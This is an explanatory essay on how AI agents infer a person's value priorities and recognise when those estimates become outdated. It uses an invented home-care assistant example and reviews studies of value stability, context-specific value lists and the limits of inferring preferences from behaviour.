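# How AI agents can recognise when their estimates of a person's values no longer apply

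## What does an AI agent estimate when it infers a person's values?

An AI agent is a computer program that makes decisions or takes actions on someone's behalf with some independence. Many of those decisions have no answer that suits everybody, because they trade one thing people care about against another. Researchers call the problem of making agents act in line with what people care about *value alignment*. *Value inference* is the part of that problem that involves finding out what people care about, and how much. Even a good estimate can become wrong when the person or their circumstances change, and nothing in the stored estimate shows that this has happened.

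In an invented home-care case, an older woman lives alone with an assistant that uses a few sensors to track when she gets up, how often she opens the fridge and whether she goes out. Each evening the assistant decides whether to share the day's record with her family. Sharing makes her safer, because her daughter would notice a day without movement, but it gives her less privacy, because her daughter would also see everything else in the record. A panel in the hallway shows the decision, and anyone standing there can reverse it before the data is sent.

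### Values, goals and preferences

A *value* is an abstract motivation, such as privacy or safety, that guides many of a person's decisions. Most computer scientists who work on values take the idea from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz writes in *Understanding values* (2022) that values differ from norms and attitudes because they apply across specific actions and situations. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends (European Social Survey, *ESS core questionnaire human values*, 2023).

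*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 172 papers and finds that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. It proposes to distinguish the three. Values are the most general. Goals form when values are applied in a particular context. Preferences are priorities between options and outcomes, and they rest on goals and values. Schwartz, by contrast, describes values themselves as "desirable goals". In the home-care case, safety is a value, "someone should find out within a few hours if I fall" is a goal, and wanting the record to go out tonight is a preference. The agent sees only the preference, and any goal or value it infers from that is uncertain. McKinlay and colleagues point out that even a goal does not necessarily reveal the values that led to it.

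*Value priorities* are the relative importance that a person gives to the values that bear on a decision. Many papers call them "value preferences", and call a person's whole ordering a "value system". *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) represents priorities in the simplest way, by giving each value a positive weight so that the weights sum to 1. If only privacy and safety bear on the decision, a single number *w* is enough, because privacy gets weight *w* and safety gets 1 − *w*.

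Some made-up figures show what an agent can learn about *w*. Suppose that on an ordinary evening sharing the record adds 0.3 to the woman's safety and takes 0.5 from her privacy, on a common scale. Sharing then suits her only if 0.3 × (1 − *w*) is larger than 0.5 × *w*, which means *w* must be below 0.375. For three months she reverses nearly every decision to share. The assistant can conclude that her *w* is probably above 0.375, and it stops sharing. It cannot tell whether *w* is 0.4 or 0.9, because both produce the same behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise defines a value system as an ordering of options and counts two formulas as equivalent if they yield the same ordering.

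A *value estimate* is the agent's current belief about a person's value priorities, together with its uncertainty about that belief. In *Value Faces* (2026), a language model reads a person's conversations, rates how much each value matters to them, and gives a confidence score for each value. It can also answer "No data" where a conversation contains no evidence about a value. In pilot tests without that option, models gave low ratings to values that had not come up. An assistant built that way would rate privacy as unimportant to a woman who never talks about it.

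The calculation above also used two scores, 0.3 and 0.5, which describe how sharing affects each value and are not part of her priorities. Finding these scores is a separate task. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it value learning and notes that value inference does not cover it. If an agent has the scores wrong, the weights it infers for her priorities will be wrong too.

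The remaining concept is *context*, the features of a situation (time, place, people present, task, circumstances) that can change which values matter or how they rank. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) formally defines a context as a set of properties, and the agent is in that context when all of them hold. In this model, each context has its own importance figures for the same set of value concepts, with zero for a concept that does not count there.

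Osman and d'Inverno's running example is an app through which people ask each other for everyday help. A group of single parents took fairness to mean that nobody should keep asking for help without ever offering it. That rule made no sense for a group that supports older people, who mostly ask and seldom volunteer, so that group took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Context can therefore change what a value means in practice as well as how high it ranks. Osman and d'Inverno leave to future work the function that would determine how important each value is in a given context, which is most of what an assistant in someone's hallway would need.

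This is consistent with Schwartz. People keep the same values from one situation to the next but may rank them differently. For example, someone who generally puts freedom above safety may put safety first during a pandemic.

### The steps of value inference

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the pandemic example and also sets out the steps that much later work refers to. The first step, *identification*, is to determine which values are relevant to the context. Liscio and colleagues consider general lists of human values too generic for practical use. A wrong list does harm before any estimating starts. Suppose the assistant's designers listed only privacy and safety, while the woman holds her data back because she fears that her children will use it to argue for a care home. She is protecting her independence, but the assistant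 will classify her motive as privacy and wrongly predict that she would hide the record from her doctor as well.

The next step, *estimation*, works out how this person ranks the values on the list. The discussion of *w* above concerns this step. Groups also require *aggregation*, which combines several people's priorities into one set using a rule that somebody has to choose. A utilitarian rule puts the common ranking as close as possible to the majority's, while an egalitarian rule minimises its distance from the ranking of whoever it serves worst. If the woman and her two children all counted equally, and both children put safety first, the utilitarian rule would favour sharing, while the egalitarian rule would look for a ranking somewhere between hers and theirs. An assistant that acts for her alone should not aggregate, though it can do so by accident if several people use the same panel.

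Liscio's doctoral thesis, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), reworked the scheme for a single person. It dropped aggregation from the core steps and put *classification*, the detection of values in what people write or say, between the other two. The change reflects how much Liscio expects to learn from people's words.

The 2023 paper also describes what an agent should do when an estimate looks odd. A citizen named Amber takes part in an online deliberation about COVID-19 rules, and her estimated priorities differ noticeably from those of the group. Her agent considers three explanations: the list of values omits something that matters to her, the agent has misread her behaviour, or she disputes that she differs from the group at all. It then asks her about concrete choices, such as why she voted for a particular proposal. This is sensible, but all three explanations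 concern an estimate that was wrong from the start. Liscio and colleagues say that priorities change over time and that estimation must therefore be iterative, but Amber's agent has no check for an estimate that was once right and no longer is.

### Choices, reasons and survey answers

The most obvious evidence of a person's values is what they do, and *inverse reinforcement learning* is the standard technique for using it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome, and the program learns behaviour that earns a high score. In the inverse version, the program observes someone's actions and searches for a reward function under which those actions would have made sense. A variant, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, adds feedback from the person.

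Both need an assumption about how people's values lead to their actions, usually that people act more or less rationally. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that the same assumption also links one value to another. If the woman wants above all to stay in her own flat, and a bad fall would force her to leave, she has reason to value safety, even if she has never made a choice that shows it. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of social preferences, concludes that an observer can recover the values behind a choice from the choice itself, with calibrated uncertainty. Liscio and colleagues are more doubtful, partly because an observer may not be able to tell from behaviour alone what a person values and how rationally they pursue it.

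A person's stated reasons can correct a wrong inference from their choices. In the spring of 2020, Dutch researchers asked citizens which COVID-19 restrictions the government should lift first, and why. One person who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote that "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona." From the choice alone, an agent might infer that this person valued freedom over safety, but the reason shows that they were worried about people dying.

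When a person's choices and stated reasons suggest different values, Liscio (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, gives priority to the reasons. He argues on philosophical grounds that if people weigh their values before choosing, their explanations should reflect those values. His results suggest that dealing with such conflicts explicitly improves the estimates. However, his thesis reports no significant difference between his way of picking which answers to query and standard methods. McKinlay and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Siebert and co-authors, in which adding choices to reasons helped only a little compared with using the reasons alone. So in these surveys the reasons seem to carry most of the information. How far that helps a home-care assistant is unclear, because the surveys invited people to explain their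 choices, and people at home don't usually do so unless the assistant asks.

The traditional alternative is a questionnaire, which asks people directly how important various values are to them and is easy to repeat. Liscio and colleagues object that the answers tend to be hypothetical and incomplete, and that the questions lack context. For example, a woman who ticks "privacy is very important to me" has said little about whether her daughter may know that she got up at noon.

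### One change in behaviour, four explanations

Back in the flat, the assistant has kept the record private for weeks, in line with its estimate. Then, on five evenings in a row, someone at the panel reverses the decision and the data goes out. Here are four stories that would each produce exactly that log:

- A nurse is staying for a week. With a stranger in the house who sees when she gets up anyway, the woman finds that withholding the record from her family protects very little.
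- She has just come home from hospital after a fall.
- Nothing around her has changed. She has thought about it and decided that she would rather have her family know.
- Her daughter is visiting and has been operating the panel.

The nurse causes a *context shift*, a change of situation that calls for a different value estimate although the person has not changed her mind. In the made-up figures, suppose her true *w* is 0.6 and the nurse's presence cuts the privacy loss from sharing from 0.5 to 0.1. Sharing now suits anyone with a *w* below 0.75, including her. An assistant that still assumes a loss of 0.5 can explain her choice only by lowering its estimate of *w* below 0.375 while the nurse is there. A better-informed assistant could leave *w* alone and correct the loss. Whether to adjust *w* or the loss is partly a matter of convention. Either way, applying the old estimate as before gives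 the wrong answer tonight, but will probably give the right one again next week.

The change of mind is a *value change*, a change in a person's priorities that holds even when the situation is the same as before. In this case, the old estimate is wrong tonight and will remain wrong.

In both stories the assistant holds an *outdated estimate*, one that earlier evidence supported but that no longer fits the person in the present situation. An estimate that was wrong from the start is not outdated in this sense. Neither is the estimate in the fourth story, because the mother's priorities have not changed when the daughter presses the button. The danger in that case is that the assistant will replace a good estimate of the mother with a rough estimate of the daughter, and then share the mother's data based on it.

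It is hard to tell whether the fall caused a context shift or a value change. It may be a context shift, because she is now unsteady and at greater risk, so sharing adds perhaps 0.9 to her safety where it used to add 0.3. That increase is enough to make a woman whose *w* was 0.6 all along start sharing. It may also be a value change, because hours on the kitchen floor may have led her to value safety more, and she may continue to do so after her balance comes back. By definition, her values have changed if her new priorities hold when the situation is the same as before. So if she recovers fully and goes back to keeping her data private, it was a context shift, and if she keeps sharing, her values changed. She may never recover fully, though, in which case the agent can never apply this test.

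A sharper definition would probably not help. If "has had a serious fall" counts as a feature of the situation, then every later evening is a new context, and even a permanent change in values counts as a context shift. The choice of description still matters in practice, because it affects whether the assistant should keep the old estimate for when she is steady on her feet again or discard it.

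### Three time scales

McKinlay and colleagues sort changes by how quickly they can happen. Context changes fastest, sometimes between one decision and the next. In their example, a social care robot may need to act on different values with a patient, a care professional and a relative, and may have to switch in the time it takes to move from one room to another.

Over longer periods, people themselves change. For example, a social media user may at first want entertainment and get it, but later decide to put mental health first. A recommender that once suited this person then works against them. McKinlay and colleagues conclude that a system needs to reassess its users regularly, but add that nobody knows how often, and that each reassessment intrudes on people's privacy and takes up their attention.

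Societies change slowest, over years, decades or centuries. People no longer fight duels over honour, for example, though they still understand the idea. Updating the estimate of one woman's values doesn't deal with that kind of change, and McKinlay and colleagues advise building systems that their owners can revise or replace. In home care, the change might be in what families think it proper to know about each other, and a manufacturer may have written the older view into the default settings years earlier.

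An agent cannot identify the kind of change from its timing. The nurse's visit is a change of context, the fastest kind, yet its effect lasts a week. A change of mind belongs with the slower changes in people, yet the woman may change hers in one sleepless night. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) draws on earlier research to make a similar contrast between a person's broader hierarchy of values, which generally changes slowly over years, and the priorities people report, which brief interventions can shift. Merely asking people to reflect on their values can also shift those reported priorities, which is awkward for an assistant whose best way of finding out is to ask.

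## How much do people's value priorities vary with the situation?

If a person's value priorities were the same in every situation, an agent could learn them once, in whichever situation gave the best evidence, and apply them everywhere else. Researchers disagree about how stable people's priorities are across situations.

Schwartz's claim that values apply across situations is compatible with a person ranking those values differently in different situations. De Wet, Wetzelhütter and Bacher (2019), in *Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire*, attribute a stronger reading to Schwartz, in which a person has the same priorities at work, at school and at home. They add that this assumption influenced the design of his questionnaire. The questionnaire describes a series of people and asks respondents how similar each one is to them, and its standard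 version doesn't specify a setting.

Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues argue in *What Values should an Agent Align with?* that context affects which values are relevant, what they mean and how a person ranks them. Only the claim about ranking contradicts the stronger reading of Schwartz.

So an intermediate view is possible, in which a person has one stable ranking and the situation determines which of those values are *engaged*, meaning at stake in the decision. Suppose, with invented weights, that the woman in the flat gives 0.4 to independence, 0.3 to privacy, 0.2 to safety and 0.1 to company. The nightly decision about her record engages only privacy and safety, whose weights become 0.6 and 0.4 when rescaled to sum to 1. Then a doctor asks for the record to judge whether she can go on living alone. This also engages her independence, so the rescaled weights are 0.44 for independence,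 0.33 for privacy and 0.22 for safety. The weight on privacy has almost halved, although nothing about her has changed. But privacy still counts one and a half times as much as safety. If her ranking depended on the context, that ratio could change too, and with the doctor she might put safety first.

How much an agent has to learn depends heavily on whether a person's ranking of values stays the same across situations. If it does, an assistant in a new situation only has to work out which values are at stake, and it can do some of that without asking her. If her ranking changes, her evenings at the panel are weak evidence of what she wants at the doctor's, and the assistant has to estimate her priorities again. Models that give each context its own weights allow for this, but they need evidence from each context. An assistant will ask her unnecessary questions if it wrongly assumes that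 her ranking changes, and will act on an outdated estimate if it wrongly assumes that her ranking is stable.

### The same people, asked about different settings

De Wet and colleagues tested whether the setting people have in mind changes how they rank their values. They gave a values questionnaire to 52 sociology students at a university in Austria and 61 at one in South Africa. The students first filled in the standard version, then a version with their family and home in mind, and two weeks later a version with the university in mind. The researchers concluded that the students had one universal set of values, but that the setting they were thinking about "somewhat influenced" how they ranked them.

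That is modest evidence against a perfectly fixed ranking. The samples were small, and the university version came two weeks after the others, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation over that time. The students were also only thinking about home, and being there might have a stronger effect.

A pandemic changes people's circumstances far more than a new instruction on a questionnaire does. *Basic human values during the COVID-19 outbreak* (Bonetto, Dezecache and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,025 people in France, recruited through social media, during the first lockdown. Participants rated 21 of Schwartz's portraits from 0 ("not like me at all") to 100 ("very much like me"), first for their usual life and then for the time since the virus had reached France. The average ratings were as follows.

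| Values | Usual life | During the outbreak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence (concern for others) | 81.3 | 82.3 | +1.0 |
| Openness to change | 67.6 | 57.8 | −9.8 |
| of which self-direction | 73.3 | 65.4 | −7.9 |
| Conservation (stability and tradition) | 49.9 | 61.0 | +11.2 |
| of which security | 56.8 | 71.1 | +14.3 |
| Self-enhancement (power and achievement) | 35.0 | 22.5 | −12.5 |

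On average, conservation overtook openness to change. Security went from 16.5 points below self-direction to 5.7 points above it. This shift is similar to the example of people prioritising safety over freedom in a pandemic.

But the averages don't show how many individuals reversed the order of their priorities. Participants also gave both sets of ratings in one sitting, so they rated their usual life from memory. Rating the same portraits twice may also have led them to look for a difference.

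It is also unclear what the second rating measures. Someone who loves travel might feel less like an adventurous person in April 2020 only because the borders have closed, even though adventure matters to her as much as ever. She also has to think about security every time she leaves the house. On the intermediate view, her ranking of values is the same, and lockdown has only changed which ones she has reason to act on. The French ratings fit this explanation as well as they fit a real change in ranking.

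An agent might not need to settle that question if one of the ratings reliably predicted behaviour better. Bonetto and colleagues used both ratings in a regression to predict how strictly people said they had obeyed the movement restrictions. For conservation, the outbreak rating predicted compliance (a standardised coefficient of 0.22) and the usual rating added nothing (−0.03). For self-transcendence, the usual rating predicted compliance (0.15) and the outbreak rating added nothing (−0.03). So the more recent estimate was not always more useful. But these coefficients are small, and participants rated their own compliance at 94 out of 100 on average, which leaves little variation to predict.

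### The same people, followed over time

Surveying people before and during a crisis avoids relying on their memory of what they valued earlier. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of German students, summarises a Polish study of this kind by Bojanowska and co-authors, who surveyed adults nine months before the first lockdown and again two and four weeks into it. Both times during lockdown, people gave more importance than before to following rules, humility, nature and tolerance, and less to pleasure. The importance of security and caring had risen at two weeks but was back near its starting level at four.

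By the fourth week, security had returned to its earlier priority, even though the lockdown was still in force. An agent that had learned "during lockdown, this person puts security first" would have recognised the context but ranked the person's values wrongly. Perhaps people had been responding to the shock of the first days, or had got used to the danger.

Accounts of the Polish results differ. The German paper reports that self-direction in thought became more important, whereas Bonetto and colleagues cite the same Polish study as evidence that self-direction became less important. *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19* (Potocan and Nedelko, 2023) reports that, among 85 business students in Slovenia, all four groups of values lost importance during lockdown and afterwards moved back towards their earlier levels. A general fall need not affect priorities, though,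 because a student who rates every value ten points lower still ranks them in the same order.

People have also temporarily valued security more after other threats. *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* describes a study in which security became more important to Finnish adolescents after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but its importance soon returned to its earlier level. During the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, young Israelis gave more importance to security, tradition and power, and less to self-direction and pleasure, among other values.

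*The Structure of Value Change* reports four longitudinal studies in which people's compatible values tended to rise or fall together, while conflicting ones moved in opposite directions. So an assistant with good evidence that security has become more important to someone has some reason to check its estimate of how much they value independence.

Without a crisis, people's answers about their values change slowly. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 young adults three times at four-year intervals. They measured *rank-order stability*, a correlation that is 1 if everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else on a value and 0 if earlier places don't predict later ones. It averaged 0.69 across the ten values over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*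 found that values were nearly as stable as personality traits over three years. However, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* cites an Australian study with lower correlations over two years, 0.58 for self-direction and only 0.26 for power.

Even a high correlation is weak evidence that a person's priorities have stayed the same, because rank-order stability compares people with each other, while an agent needs to compare one person's values with each other. Suppose a wave of burglaries led everyone in a sample to rate safety 20 points higher. Their ranking on safety would not change, so the correlation for safety would be 1, but many of them would put safety above privacy for the first time.

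A *profile correlation* is closer to what an agent needs, since it compares one person's whole hierarchy of values at two times. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* used both measures over three years and found that other people's reports of someone's values were no less stable than the person's own. This suggests that the stability doesn't come only from people repeating a favourite description of themselves, although friends and relatives can also keep an outdated view of someone.

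Knowing whose values are likely to change would help, but the evidence is limited. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and found change mainly among Millennials, and clear differences between generations. Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used data from 10,860 Dutch adults over 11 years and found few differences between people born at different times. They also note that most longitudinal studies of adults cover three years or less and use convenience samples.

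Population averages may be a poor guide to the values of someone who has just had a bad fall. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* lists events after which researchers have found changes in people's values, including the diagnosis of a serious illness, migration and a military mission in Afghanistan.

Stability over the years also doesn't show whether people's priorities vary with the situation, because most of these questionnaires ask people about themselves in general. A woman could give the same answers in 2010 and 2018 and, throughout that time, put privacy first with her family and safety first with her doctor.

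### Hypothetical and real choices

Filling in a questionnaire is itself a situation, and an unusual one, because the answers have no consequences. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared what people say they would do in a moral dilemma with what they do in one. They brought 192 students, one at a time, into a laboratory with an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter told them that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine gave no shocks, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students read a description of the same set-up and said what they would do.

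Of the students who only read about the dilemma, 34% said they would leave the button alone, compared with 16% who did so when they faced the cages. All the students had beforehand judged ten hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. These judgments predicted what students said they would do about the imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict what students did about the real ones. They did predict how much the students in the laboratory doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

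A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the groups differ, and when Evans and Brandt tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accept this criticism in their reply, but point out that the study was too small for that test and call the study "far from conclusive" on whether the groups differ. The gap between 34% and 16% doesn't depend on the disputed test, but it comes from comparing different people, so it cannot show that any one student would have said one thing and done another.

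In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later preprint from the same line of research, 794 participants across two studies decided whether to let two people receive a real, painful shock or to give it to a third person instead. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted behaviour "moderately", though Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". So an agent that asks people about imaginary cases learns something about what they will do, but should stay quite uncertain.

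In the second half of that experiment, after watching the volunteers receive the shocks, the participants faced the same choice again. About a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before," one explained. Bostyn reports that people's first decision did not predict their second.

The intermediate view offers a better explanation than a third of the participants changing their values in a few minutes. These people may have cared about fairness all along, but it wasn't at stake until the first shock because, before then, nobody had suffered and there was nothing to even out. An agent that recorded only the room, the people and the button would have classed both rounds as the same context and found the participants inconsistent. The fairness explanation relies on what participants said about their own motives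 after choosing, and people can be wrong about those.

### The Axies study

If different situations engage different values, the identification step of value inference has to produce a separate list of values for each situation. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues developed Axies, a method for doing this, and compared its lists with Schwartz's ten general values.

The method starts from a large collection of opinions about one topic. Each annotator reads opinions one at a time and writes down the values behind them, along with keywords. Because nobody can read tens of thousands of opinions, a program chooses each one to be as different as possible from those the group has read and from the values the annotator has noted. Annotators stop when new opinions no longer change their lists. They then meet to merge their lists, starting with the most similar pairs of values, and agree on a goal that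 defines each value.

Six annotators, all researchers on topics related to values, worked in two groups of three. Each group produced one list of values for COVID-19 measures and one for energy policy. The COVID-19 opinions came from the Dutch survey about lifting restrictions, which had 59,461 usable answers, and the energy opinions came from a survey in a Dutch municipality, which had 3,221. The four lists had between 9 and 14 values each. The COVID-19 values included mental health and economic security, and the energy values included landscape preservation and energy independence.

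Two "policy experts", graduate students with a background in technology and policy, then rated every value without knowing which list it came from. They judged whether knowing citizens' preferences about the value would help a policy maker in that context. For each context, the values that the annotators had found there scored higher than those from the other context and higher than Schwartz's. Liscio and colleagues measured the gap with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a value drawn at random from one list has a higher rating than one drawn from the other, minus the probability that it has a lower rating. Compared with Schwartz's values, the delta was 0.92 for energy values and 0.66 for COVID-19 values, and both count as large. These figures are less reliable than they look because there were only two raters, who discussed their disagreements before giving their final ratings.

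Some values were useful in both contexts. Fairness and equality, which came from the COVID-19 lists, also scored above the midpoint for energy. Schwartz's values did better for COVID-19 than for energy, probably because the pandemic affected many parts of life.

Next, 72 crowd workers used the lists to label 100 opinions from each survey. They found Schwartz's values as clear as the COVID-19 values and clearer than the energy values, but they attached the context-specific values to opinions more often. Agreement about which values applied was low for every list and lowest for Schwartz's. The context-specific lists may have done better partly because the annotators had built them from the same surveys the opinions came from. The number of values on a list is unlikely to explain all of the difference, since one of the COVID-19 lists had nine values and Schwartz's had ten.

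Axies gives good evidence that different contexts call for different lists of values, and that lists fitted to a context are more specific and easier to apply. It does not show that a person's ranking of their values changes between contexts, because the annotators and crowd workers were interpreting other people's opinions and nobody ranked their own values in both contexts. The pandemic example in the paper's introduction is an illustration that the experiments did not test.

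Using a separate list of values for each topic also makes a change in ranking harder to detect. If a man puts landscape preservation above energy independence on one list, and mental health above economic security on another, an agent has to translate both lists into common terms to tell whether he ranked his values the same way. Schwartz's values are the obvious candidate, but when Liscio and colleagues compared which opinions received which labels, they found mostly weak overlap between Schwartz's values and their own.

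Liscio and colleagues also suggest that the differences between two contexts' value lists may indicate how different the contexts are. An assistant could use this as a rough guide to how far an estimate is likely to carry over. Someone still has to decide where one context ends and another begins, because Axies only works once the context has been defined. For example, the COVID-19 lists come from the opinions of Dutch residents in general, and the researchers warn that these lists may not suit healthcare workers, whom they would treat as a separate context.

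## Why is a change that matters hard to recognise?

In a variant of the home-care case, the woman herself decides each evening whether the day's record goes to her family. For months she shared it on about 20% of evenings, but she has shared it on four of the last five. The assistant has to work out whether its estimate of her priorities still applies.

### Five explanations for one week

She may just have had an unusual week. If her rate is still 20% and the evenings are independent, the probability of exactly four shares in five evenings is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064. If her rate has risen to 80%, the probability is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096. The week is 64 times as probable at the new rate as at the old one, so chance is a poor explanation.

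Chance is still a possible explanation. If the assistant had initially given such a rise in her rate a probability of 1 in 100, it should now put the odds of a rise at 64 to 99, a probability of about 39%. A second week like the first would multiply the odds by 64 again, to about 41 to 1 in favour of a rise. The assistant can therefore wait to find out whether the change was due to chance, but waiting helps much less in telling apart the possible reasons for a real rise.

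| Explanation | What might have happened | What should become of the old estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing | Keep it |
| New belief | She wrongly thinks that her family now sees only a one-line summary | Keep it, and tell her what they see |
| New constraint | Her phone is broken, and the record is her only way to let her daughter know she is all right | Keep it for when the phone works again |
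| Unrecorded context | A nurse is staying, and the assistant doesn't know | Keep it for other weeks |
| New priorities | She has decided that she would rather have her family know | Replace it |

The nurse's presence and a change of mind are two explanations that both predict a rate of 80%. Each gives the week a probability of 0.4096, so the ratio between them is 1 and the assistant ends the week with the same odds it started with. Fifty more evenings at 80% would not change those odds either, provided the nurse stays. The assistant needs an evening on which the two explanations make different predictions, such as the first one after the nurse has left.

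*What Do You Care About* (Luo, Dastani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formal method for this kind of elimination. In its example, a robot sees its user drop a cup of coffee and become upset, and infers that he cares about either the cup or the coffee. Later he drops an empty cup and doesn't mind, so the robot concludes that he cares about the coffee. The paper points out that such a conclusion depends on what the robot has observed so far.

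It also depends on the user caring about the same thing on both days. Suppose he was upset about the cup because it was a present, and has since fallen out with the person who gave it to him. He will drop the empty cup just as calmly, and the robot will wrongly conclude that he had been upset about the coffee. Using old observations to interpret new ones is reasonable if the person's values have stayed the same, but the assistant in the flat is still trying to find out whether they have.

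### Behaviour does not fix preferences

The table is based on the assumption that the woman does roughly what suits her, given what she believes and can do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proved that without an assumption of this kind, even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour does not narrow down their preferences.

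They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function *R*, which scores outcomes, and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the *policy* π, the rule for what the person does in each situation. A pair fits the person if *p*(*R*) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it is given. Depending on the planner, how the woman spends her evenings could fit a love of privacy, a love of publicity or a wish to annoy her son.

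This is worse than the earlier difficulty with *w*, the weight on privacy. Weights of 0.4 and 0.9 led to the same choices about the record, but a different choice could have distinguished them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume their observer knows exactly what the person does in every situation, so there is nothing left to observe.

A change in behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. The woman may share more often because *R* has changed, for example because she now values safety more. She may also share more often because *p* has changed. Perhaps new painkillers make her too drowsy to read the panel, so she presses the nearer button. In that case the old estimate of *R* is still right, but an assistant that follows her behaviour will discard it.

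A person's beliefs also make it harder to infer her values from her actions. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice has a strong hand, but her opponent Bob has been playing as if his is stronger. She calls rather than folds. Perhaps she wants the money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and has concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning might be able to tell which explanation was true. In practice, people would watch how she plays when she already knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that judging others this way already relies on many assumptions about them.

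### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Most of the pairs that fit are absurd, so the obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function is a very short program that yields the policy. But three ridiculous pairs are hardly any longer than the policy itself:

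- The woman has no preferences, and her planner simply produces what she does.
- All she wants at each moment is to do exactly what she is doing, and she always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and always picks the worst action.

Every sensible account of a person can also be reversed, by reversing all of the person's preferences and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever preferences it receives. A woman who wants privacy and is good at getting it is then described as wanting exposure and being equally good at avoiding it. Both accounts fit the same behaviour and are about equally long.

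Simplicity favours the ridiculous pairs only if the sensible account is also clearly longer than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but call this a conjecture. They say a sensible account has to specify every bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and after centuries of trying nobody has found a simple method for inferring motives from behaviour.

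These arguments are weaker than the proofs. They show that a sensible account is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest program for her behaviour. If wants and habits actually produce the behaviour, describing them may be the shortest program. The same reasoning would also seem to count against simplicity in physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. The best reply to these objections is that a sensible account has to include which of her actions are mistakes, and her behaviour doesn't contain that information.

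That dispute is open, but settling it would not rule out the mirror image, which reads the person's values backwards. Even if the sensible account were the shortest of all, its mirror image would be longer only by a couple of minus signs. The usual weighting halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length, so a few extra bits give little protection against this error.

An assistant can still predict which button she will press, because a prediction requires only her policy. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a later post on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, distinguishes forecasting what someone will do from attributing preferences to them, which people do in order to satisfy those preferences. The assistant needs to know her preferences when it acts for her in a situation where she has never made a choice, or when it has to decide whether a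 button press counts if she was drowsy.

### Which assumptions are enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, to infer a person's preferences, an observer needs *normative assumptions* that observation cannot supply. These are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. Researchers have since tried to find out how few are enough.

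*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites a result that an agent can identify a fully rational person's reward function if it can design a series of tasks for them. Nobody in the flat is fully rational, so the agent can't rely on this result.

Another option is to assume a particular kind of imperfection. In the usual model, *Boltzmann rationality*, people are more likely to take better actions but sometimes take worse ones. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem for a closely related model. If the observer knows how actions lead to outcomes and how the person discounts the future, behaviour determines the reward function except for a term that depends only on the person's state. This term works like a bonus for entering a state and a penalty for leaving it that cancel each other out, so it never affects what the person does.

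That approach depends on the model being right. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who allows a month for a paper, expects to need two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that the student discounts the future steeply might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant trying to help would then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

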